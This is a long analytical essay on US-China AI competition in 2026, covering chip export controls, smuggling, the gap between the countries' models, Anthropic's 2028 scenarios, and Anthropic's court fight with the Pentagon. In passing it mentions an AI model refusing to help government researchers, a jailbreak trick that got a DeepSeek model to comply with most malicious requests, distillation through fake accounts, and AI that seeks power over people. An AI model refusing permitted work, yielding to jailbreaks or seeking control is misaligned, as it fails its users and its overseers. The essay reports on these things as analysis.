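As Amodei predicted, China's own chips have not caught up with American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China published in May, cites an analysis of the plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. In 2025 Amodei estimated that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei and expected the gap to close over ten or twenty years, though he acknowledged that export controls might speed this up.

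The evidence on smuggling supports Amodei's case less well. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide. American prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That falls between his two figures, and it is only one case. But smugglers are clearly not meeting the demand. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

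Chinese companies could also rent chips, a third route that Amodei's essay did not discuss. American law restricted the sale of chips to China but let Chinese companies use chips located in other countries over the internet. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia. A Chinese company could therefore train a very good model even if it had few advanced chips in China.

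The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in place, and gives data centres with such customers 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers now also generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

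How much this matters will depend on enforcement, and the record is not encouraging. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed's supplies, and President Trump suggested that Commerce may have delayed to avoid upsetting China.

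### Washington approves, Beijing declines

Some American officials were approving chip sales to China while others were trying to stop smuggling. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China under earlier restrictions. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) noted that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. The government cleared the H20 for sale again a few months later, and in December 2025 it cleared the much more powerful H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported the reasoning that China might work less hard on its own chips if it could buy good American ones, while America kept the best for itself.

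In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directed officials to judge each application to export certain advanced chips to China, instead of refusing them by default. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number its maker has shipped for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports will not delay American orders.

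Nvidia exported very few H200 chips to China. In February, it had permission to export a small number and had earned nothing from them. By May the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that none had arrived and that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. An official statement in July still described H200 exports as minimal. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

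By November, around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping these chips. It had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the latest quarter, though that total may include chips other than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, the price would have been at most $4,000 each, far below the roughly $20,000 that Amodei's figures imply for a Hopper chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high.

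Amodei had counted on export controls alone to keep millions of chips out of China. For much of 2026, China's government kept many of them out itself. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Alexander's fear that chip sales would cut the American advantage to 2x has therefore not come true, mostly because China refused the chips and not because the United States withheld them. Beijing could still decide to accept them, and the chips in Hong Kong are a short drive from the mainland.

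### How far behind the models are

China's shortage of chips has not produced a comparable gap in models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 4 months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were "at least several months ahead".

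None of these figures measures the gap between the two countries. Epoch compares two ways of releasing a model rather than two countries, and Anthropic says that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. China may therefore be closer than the open-weight figure suggests. But American companies also hold models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the model that most alarmed security experts, only to selected partners, so a comparison of public models would have missed it. The British figure covers only two models and one kind of work, and a model can be good at hacking but mediocre at biology.

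Tests may also make the trailing country look closer than it is. SiliconANGLE reported that Amodei, at Davos in January 2026, dismissed DeepSeek's R1 as "very optimized" for a limited list of benchmarks. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but optimizing for benchmarks is a common problem, and a model trained on a rival's answers may do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. Finally, comparing each country's best model leaves out how many chips each country has. A country with ten times as many chips can run many more copies of an equally good model.

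The measured gaps are imperfect evidence, but they fit the right-hand column of the table better than the left. If Alexander was right that America had a 10x advantage, that advantage seems to have produced a lead closer to 7 months than to 20. Chinese companies have scaled up their training runs quickly by smuggling or renting chips, or have saved time in some other way, such as copying. Beijing also reportedly wanted companies to reserve the H200s for training and run finished models on Chinese chips, which would get the most out of a small supply.

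### Which of the two worlds

Amodei argued that whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar depends on whether China can get millions of chips. According to CNA, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had by October 2026 placed orders for over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. These orders literally meet both of his thresholds, millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, but the cards are weaker chips that comply with the export controls, and they may not all have been delivered. The relevant measure is total computing power, in which America has a very large advantage.

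However, Amodei defined the unipolar and bipolar worlds by who has the models, and by that definition 2026 is closer to the bipolar world. If Chinese companies match each American model about half a year later, each unipolar period lasts about half a year. He also expected rising training costs to quickly end the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models, but almost two years later it has not ended.

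The gap could still widen. Amodei's forecast covered 2026 and 2027, and there is no agreement that the powerful AI he described has arrived. He might argue that the best models do not yet need more chips than China can obtain, but that the next ones will. The November rule should make his theory easier to test. If the rule keeps Chinese companies out of foreign data centres and the gap in models has not widened by 2028, his theory will be hard to defend.

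### Stolen models

A LessWrong commenter on Amodei's essay worried about the theft of models, which would get around all of this. One reply is that China would lack the chips to run stolen models at scale, and a rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Amodei thinks the machines that train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. If 2 million chips could run 2 million copies, DeepSeek's 50,000 chips could run 50,000, or one-fortieth as many.

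Fifty thousand copies would be too few to run an economy or monitor a population of 1.4 billion, so the reply has some merit. But 50,000 tireless experts would be enough for a hacking campaign or a research programme, including research into better AI. Until November 2026, the thief could also have rented chips abroad, in Malaysia. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would multiply the number of copies by 12.

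A stolen model goes out of date, so to stay level China would have to steal the next one too, or use the first to build its own. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei worried about the theft of ideas as well as models. He said that many of the industry's secrets are worth $100 million and consist of "a few lines of code". The theft of ideas may be the harder problem. A better training method makes every chip more productive, so a shortage of chips makes the method more valuable to a thief, who can take it without copying a large file.

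Companies can also copy a model without breaking in. In what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, Chinese developers open thousands of fake accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. Anthropic considers this and illicit access to chips the two main reasons China has stayed close. An intellectual property lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs in 2025 thought it would be hard to show that training on another model's outputs alone legally counts as copying. Distillation helps explain a gap of only a few months, but it could not by itself put China ahead, since somebody else has to build the original model first.

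### Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and Ding's reply

Anthropic brought much of this together in its May 2026 paper, which sets out two scenarios for 2028. The company expects AI that transforms economies and the balance of power to have arrived by then. In the first scenario, America tightens export controls, prevents distillation and promotes its AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Democracies have time to set the rules, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate. In the second, America leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster, improves its hacking, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

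The paper is more careful than Amodei's 2025 essay in some respects. It rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line, and recognises that a country can have the best models and still lose its advantage by failing to use them. But the lead of 12 to 24 months is a goal, and there is little evidence that the proposed policies would achieve it. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stronger controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China. By the formula above, that would give a lead of 21 months if Chinese training budgets stay flat and 8 months if they grow tenfold a year. The paper also blames loopholes for the small gap in models while crediting the controls for the lead that remains, so almost any gap would have seemed to support its argument.

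The most thorough criticism came two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how new technologies affect the power of states. He compared the paper to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions.

Ding has heard since 2017 that transformative AI is two years away, and he asked why Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028. The question is slightly unfair, because AI that arrives in 2027 will still exist in 2028, but he is right that the paper's urgency depends on a date that nobody knows.

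Ding's research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they took decades to change economies and armies, whereas Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military capability in weeks. Electricity, for example, affected armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers who had AI write all their code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up after it. Software security offers Anthropic a good counterexample. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, though browsers are easier to change than armies.

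Ding's most important point is about how long AI will take to affect national power. If it takes ten years or more, export controls mostly give China time and a reason to build its own chip industry. If it takes two years, China will not have finished building one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the next ten years were the critical period, so he and Ding agree on much of the mechanism but disagree about the timing.

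Amodei had claimed that China would be better at using AI in a bipolar world. Ding answered that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate and that China's armed forces are worse than America's at drawing on private technology. But Alexander expects China to do best in applications because it already leads in manufacturing and infrastructure. Ding and Alexander could both be right about different industries.

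Ding disputes the assumption that there are only two possible futures. He thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression would spread around the world if China kept pace in AI. He sees this as the reverse of an earlier mistake, when people expected the internet to make China free. He also doubts that there are separate American and Chinese systems to choose between. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use a Chinese model.

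Ding conceded some merit in the argument that the Chinese government would have got a Chinese Mythos first, since China regulates the reporting of software flaws. But the rules are vague, and he was not convinced that such models help attackers more than defenders.

**Chinese companies depend on distillation.** Ding mostly did not address how much they rely on it. Instead, he warned that broad rules against distillation could hurt American developers, and remarked that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books.

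**A close race makes developers careless.** Anthropic noted that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. It also cited an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Ding doubted that a large lead makes AI safer, and quoted Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. That finding is about the number of competitors, and the model behind it supports Anthropic's view on the size of the lead. Ding's better argument was that tighter chip controls make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, a drawback he thought Anthropic should have acknowledged.

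A reader who admired Ding's book replied that Ding had barely considered the possibility that AI will improve enormously in a short time by helping to build better AI. Ding had mentioned it only briefly. His history of slow adoption is the best evidence available if AI resembles electricity, but Anthropic's argument is about a technology that might do much of the work of its own adoption.

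## What the American and Chinese governments have done

The case for a democratic lead depends heavily on governments' intentions, which one cannot infer from chip counts or test scores. Its defenders assume that China would pursue AGI whatever the United States did. They also assume that an American lead would be a democratic one, because voters, judges and legislators can restrain the government that holds it. By late 2026, both governments' actions had provided evidence about these assumptions but had not settled them.

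### What China's leaders say

Part of the argument that China is not really racing comes from Scott Alexander, who supports export controls. On Astral Codex Ten, he described a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". In his account, China's leaders expect to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. Until then they accept somewhat weaker models, and rely on smuggled chips and stolen methods to stay one or two years behind rather than four or five. They hope to win by using AI more widely, in humanoid robots, drones and missile targeting, while America's more capable models are used to answer questions from data centres.

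Alexander infers that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence, since anyone who did would be alarmed that a rival might reach it a year or two earlier. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power has to follow whatever its leaders believe, and they may see no point in showing alarm. Alexander also says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, although he found it similar to the conclusions of the writers Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball.

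Chinese policy documents mostly fit his description. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The numerical targets were for the size of the industry, though the overall goal sounds like racing. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes adoption and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 kept the emphasis on adoption. The headline targets are for using AI and include no deadline for building AGI.

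Critics of a race also cite Chinese officials' worry about AI, which has grown since Tegmark wrote. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Three months later China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. A Chinese standards committee had already published a framework in 2024 whose list of future dangers includes AI that seeks power and tries to take control from people. Alexander adds that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America. He thinks visible American caution might help the cautious side in that debate.

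None of these statements required China to give up much, however. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials who use it about AI often mean the security of the Party. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which has nothing to do with loss of control. A government that is behind in AI also has an obvious reason to urge caution on the one ahead. The statements are good evidence that senior Chinese officials have heard the argument about loss of control, but much weaker evidence that they would give anything up because of it.

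### What companies say and what the money shows

Chinese companies talk about AGI far more freely than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's primary objective, and by September he was talking about superintelligence.

Alexander makes an exception for Liang in a footnote. He notes that America has a similar split between technology executives who believe in superintelligence and a government focused on nearer-term concerns. But American companies have far more money than Chinese companies and more influence over their government. DeepSeek also has little access to venture capital, so Alexander expects that the state would have to lead any comparable Chinese building programme. A defender can quote Liang to show that a very capable Chinese team wants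 AGI, but whether that team gets the means to build it depends largely on other people.

Judging by the budgets, nobody in China had made such a commitment by late 2025. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI, but Alexander counts hundreds of billions of dollars of spending by companies like Google and Microsoft and sees no Chinese equivalent. The central government and state banks put 344 billion yuan into a third national fund for the chip industry in 2024. A national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with only 60 billion. This split looks like Alexander's patient ten-year plan, but chips are also what Chinese AI companies most lack, so a government in a hurry might divide the money similarly.

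American AI developers still raised far more private money than Chinese ones in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that say they are working towards AGI, listed in Hong Kong in January and raised about $600 million each. Anthropic's listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The biggest Chinese internet companies can spend far more than Zhipu, as their orders for Nvidia's weaker cards showed. The published figures probably understate what the Chinese state spends, because military budgets are secret and local governments subsidise data centres and electricity.

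### Repression and military use

Defenders of a lead have firmer evidence about how the Chinese state already uses AI. Amodei's January 2026 essay, reposted on LessWrong under its subtitle, *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power. He ranks it first because it governs the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. It has used that surveillance against the Uyghurs and exports the technology to other autocracies. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and that the Chinese people, who have no say, would suffer most from it. China's armed forces have also written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to direct weapons and make decisions.

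This is a strong reason to fear a world that the Party dominates, so it lowers the value of a Chinese victory in the payoff comparison, but it doesn't change the chance that China races. A government could very much want AI that tracks faces and guides drones without wanting AGI. If anything, a ruling party that cares this much about control has more to lose than most from a machine that nobody can control, which is what Tegmark is counting on.

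### How to tell racing from following

A country that is racing and a country that is following closely both train large models, hire the same people and announce impressive results. They should differ when their leaders have to choose between getting to AGI sooner and something else they want:

| Choice | If racing | If following | China by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Take all of them | Refuse some to help domestic chipmakers | The government kept out most H200s, while companies bought or rented what they could |
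| Money | Training runs that may never pay | Chip factories and everyday uses | State funds favour chips, and the largest companies spend on models and uses |
| Best models | Keep them secret | Release them to win users | Companies release many, but have begun to keep some of the best private |
| Laboratories | Combine them in a national project | Let companies compete | Many companies compete |

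China's refusal of the H200 is the most informative of these because it meant giving up computing power. It suggests that China is following rather than racing, since leaders who thought that AGI would arrive in two years and decide everything would probably have taken the chips and worried about Huawei later. It doesn't prove this, because they also had reason to fear depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, and they reportedly wanted companies to reserve the H200s they did get for training.

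The Chinese government looks more like a follower than a racer, though some Chinese companies seem to be racing with less money. The United States is partly similar. Its companies are clearly racing, but its government has approved chip sales to China, its main rival, and has not combined the laboratories.

China could still decide to try for the lead, though, and the closer it follows, the less warning anyone would have. On the tests in the previous section, Chinese models were only about half a year behind. Alexander also expects China to be a serious competitor in computing power by about 2035 and then probably to pull ahead, with more energy, more manufacturing and cheaper chips. He estimates that Nvidia makes a 90% profit on each advanced chip it sells in America, and expects China to make Huawei sell for much less. If America does not have superintelligence by then, he writes, "we are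 in trouble." So fast following, if it works, could keep China close until it can overtake America.

### Whether American power would stay accountable

Amodei's plan calls for a coalition of democracies, but American companies make most of the coalition's leading models, so much would depend on the US government. In the LessWrong discussion of his January essay, one commenter thought he was too optimistic about American democracy and probably too pessimistic about the Chinese Communist Party. President Donald Trump had been blustering about invading an allied state less than a week earlier, and the commenter had no doubt that he would commit atrocities around the world if he had superintelligence.

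Another comment in the thread went further, claiming that the only reason democratic leaders don't act like dictators is that they can't. The commenter would have worried less about a parliamentary democracy, because an American president personally holds so much power. The claim about dictators seems unfair to some democratic leaders, but it identifies a constraint that AI might change. A president who wants to defy the courts or ignore an election needs people to carry out orders, as autocrats do, and AI could do those people's work.

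Critics can also object to America's record of military intervention. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist, and foreigners had no vote on the decision. In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela, and reportedly used Claude in the operation, according to Al Jazeera as cited by Adevărul. The Pentagon then used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Critics can cite these reports as evidence that an American government would use an AI advantage in conflicts abroad. This matters most to people outside the United States, because a government can answer to its own voters and still be dangerous to people in other countries. Amodei's argument for a democratic lead is mostly about how governments treat their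 own citizens.

The usual reply is that the alternative is worse. Several people in the same thread argued this after the first commenter suggested that a dictator whom nobody could remove might tolerate more dissent. One answered that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already looked impossible to remove, but it still put cameras everywhere. Another thought that authoritarian rulers usually repress people far more than they need to, because crushing their enemies is one of the attractions of power. The first commenter replied that being almost perfectly safe is different from being perfectly safe, and that Vladimir Putin might be content to retire to a dacha the size of a solar system if no one could ever threaten him. There is no evidence about how perfectly safe dictators would behave, so relying on this theory would be risky.

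One can accept the comparative reply without admiring the United States. Americans can vote a president out, sue the government and read hostile newspapers, and people in China can do none of these things safely. If somebody has to hold this power, it is reasonable to prefer the government that is more used to limits on its power. But the objection is about how American institutions would work once the executive has powerful AI, and a long record of elections is only partial reassurance about that.

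### Amodei on abuse by democracies

Amodei takes this problem more seriously than many of his critics acknowledge. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of threats and democracies that are competitive in AI second. He ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres third, since their governments could seize the machines. He puts AI companies fourth, with some embarrassment, since they could use their products to brainwash an enormous number of customers.

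Amodei still wants to arm democracies, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which sometimes attacks the body. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop them from turning their armies and spies against their own people. Amodei worries that a government could use AI tools, which need very few operators, to get around these safeguards, some of which are already eroding in some democracies.

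His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He applies it to four uses:

- **Domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda:** never acceptable.
- **Fully autonomous weapons:** useful for defending countries like Ukraine, but dangerous if a handful of people can command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants great caution, and perhaps oversight from branches of government other than the executive.
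- **Strategic advice from AI:** legitimate, but open to the same abuse. He imagines a "virtual Bismarck" who could plan a seizure of power.

Existing law does not fully enforce even the absolute prohibitions. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation in a public place. Until recently this would have been pointless because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or possibly a constitutional amendment, and wants the worst uses of AI to count as crimes against humanity.

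These limits are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough in AI to contain their rivals, but a government with that much power would also be hard for its own citizens to control. He depends on legislators to act first, which they would have to do while the executive was telling them that China was catching up.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

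A month after publishing the essay, Amodei defended two of these limits against his own government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that military and intelligence staff used Claude widely for planning and analysis. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered AI too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

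Officials threatened to drop Anthropic and to designate it a "supply chain risk". They also threatened to make it remove the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He noted that the government had never given the supply chain label to an American company.

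Anthropic received the designation on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that it covered only work that customers did directly for Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would sue. President Trump had already banned Anthropic across the government, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered military contractors to do no business with it at all.

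Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked both wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views out of "a desire to make a public example", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

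The disagreement arises partly because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It cited one agency where Claude had refused to help researchers, and Anthropic's position that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malice.

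The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's speech, whereas the Washington majority saw a failed contract negotiation and found "no causal connection" with anything Anthropic had said in public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) considers these findings inconsistent. It also finds the evidence of danger weak, because the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's special version of Claude after delivery, Anthropic had already fixed the refusals, and officials had kept using Claude after calling it a risk.

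The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected this one to succeed because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

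### Whether a developer can limit its government

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon and survived. It won in one court, came within one vote of winning in another, and then sold shares in the largest listing in history. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the listing of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest up to that time, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. This difference is a challenge to the view that an American lead and a Chinese lead would be equally unaccountable.

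Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although no court has assessed that figure. A smaller company might have given in. Washington could use the same power against other companies. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in National Law Review, likewise says the ruling may let the government use a law about hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way.

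Anthropic limited only what the government could do with Claude. The Pentagon said that it would contract only with AI companies that accept any lawful use, so it can look for another supplier that agrees to those terms. A developer's refusal constrains a government only if every other capable developer also refuses, or if no other model is good enough. In the second case, one company would have a veto over national defence, and Amodei should not want that either, since he lists AI companies among the threats.

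The Pentagon's position deserves more sympathy than people who worry about AI usually give it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is a longer list than the two uses Anthropic describes. He pointed out that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers. Unlike the president who appointed Michael, Amodei cannot be voted out. There is a respectable democratic argument that a private company should not prohibit a use of AI that Congress has not prohibited.

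That argument depends on the law being adequate and on courts being willing to enforce it. Amodei had explained in his January essay why the law was not adequate. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and said that judges should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour where national security is involved. It excused his failure to follow the required procedure, partly because of the urgency of the Iran war. American checks on the executive are real, but weakest in wartime and on questions of national security. A government trying to hold a military lead in AI over China could invoke national security almost all the time.

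### If the other side held back

This conduct doesn't show how either government would act if the other refrained from building AGI, because neither has been in that position. China adopted its strategy while American companies were scaling up and American officials were restricting its supply of chips. If the United States stopped, China would soon have no one to follow. Its leaders might be relieved and put their money into factories, or they might see a chance to take the lead. Its record of following is consistent with both. American behaviour doesn't show whether a Chinese halt would slow the United States down either, since American companies are racing one another as well as China.

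A formal offer to stop would also be hard to interpret. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the two countries are at different stages, with America mostly building AI and China mostly learning to make the chips for it. If a treaty banned both from building AI, China could keep improving its chips and would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. He thinks a fair agreement would have to wait five to ten years, restrict Chinese chipmaking as well, or compensate the United States in some other way. China's leaders might therefore welcome a simple pause even if they did not fear losing control of AI.

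## Whether the advocacy fed the race

China's leaders would judge an American offer to stop partly by what influential Americans had been saying about China. Critics of the entente strategy think Amodei's essays made matters worse by helping to convince American officials that they were in a race and Chinese officials that China was the target.

For Amodei's advocacy to have fed the race, officials must have come across his argument, believed it and acted on it. They must also have been likely to act differently if he had kept quiet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an official met the argument, a 50% chance that she then believed it, a 50% chance that she acted on that belief, and only a 10% chance that she would otherwise have done something else. The chance that Amodei changed what she did is then about 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on what would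 have happened without him, which his critics have discussed least. Even a 2% chance would matter if the decision were whether to race to superintelligence.

### A question for Anthropic

Evan Hubinger works on Alignment Stress-Testing, an Anthropic team that looks for mistakes in the company's approach to safety. He asked readers of his LessWrong page, *evhub's Shortform*, what Anthropic should be doing differently. One commenter, writing after *Machines of Loving Grace* came out, wondered whether Anthropic was "partially responsible for an increased international race". The commenter's reasons were that Amodei had advocated an entente strategy and had spoken well of *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world must reach superintelligence first.

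The comment was tentative, and its author called it low effort. The author wanted Anthropic to try harder to work with Chinese AI leaders, and asked Amodei to explain two things. The first was how the winner would gain a military advantage quickly enough if, as he expects, physical obstacles slow what AGI can do. The second was what would happen if the United States raced ahead and then found that it could not safely go further, since an agreement with China would by then be harder to reach than it is now.

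Nobody from Anthropic replied below the comment, and Hubinger's user page (evhub) still showed no reply in August 2026. The lack of a reply means little, because Hubinger had said in advance that he would read the responses but probably not answer them, to avoid revealing anything private.

Other people on the page accused Anthropic of speeding up the race by building better models. This is a separate charge from the one against Amodei's essays. Building models can speed up the race between American laboratories, while essays can worsen relations between countries, and either can happen without the other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If that view is right, Anthropic has probably done more to feed a race by releasing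 Claude than Amodei has by writing essays.

### The security dilemma

Amodei's essays could do harm even if he meant only to protect democracies. In a security dilemma, a rival sees a state's precautions but not the fear behind them. The rival then takes precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the first state's fear. Both can end up less safe, although neither wanted to attack. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the same equipment serves both purposes.

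Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. If one expects the other to suddenly gain a large lead, it may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if its fears are unjustified.

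In an EA Forum article about Amodei's January 2026 essay, one critic complained that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma. The critic thought Amodei had confused autocracy with aggression, since a government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten people in other countries. The critic also argued that Amodei makes the danger he fears more likely by stressing hostility over cooperation.

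The distinction is useful, because much of Amodei's evidence about China concerns people it already governs. But the critic, who sees no clear reason for Americans to worry unless China is aggressive, goes too far in treating its aggression as doubtful everywhere. China claims Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best chips, and refuses to rule out taking it by force.

Amodei's footnote about letting everyone benefit from AI offered China some reassurance. But he gave up nothing by writing it, he could not speak for the US government, and in the same essay he hoped for a unipolar world. A cautious official in Beijing would probably plan for the worse interpretation.

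### Export controls as provocation

Export controls are a good test of this theory because they are a real policy and China's response is partly visible. In November 2024, after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, several people on the EA Forum debated whether supporters of the controls had helped bring about that call.

One critic argued that export controls were enough to start an arms race, because they amounted to a declaration of hostility and forced the two economies apart. On this view, countries that trade less with each other have less to lose from a race and more to gain. The critic also argued that the controls were hard to justify without believing that a race was coming, so their supporters must find a race acceptable.

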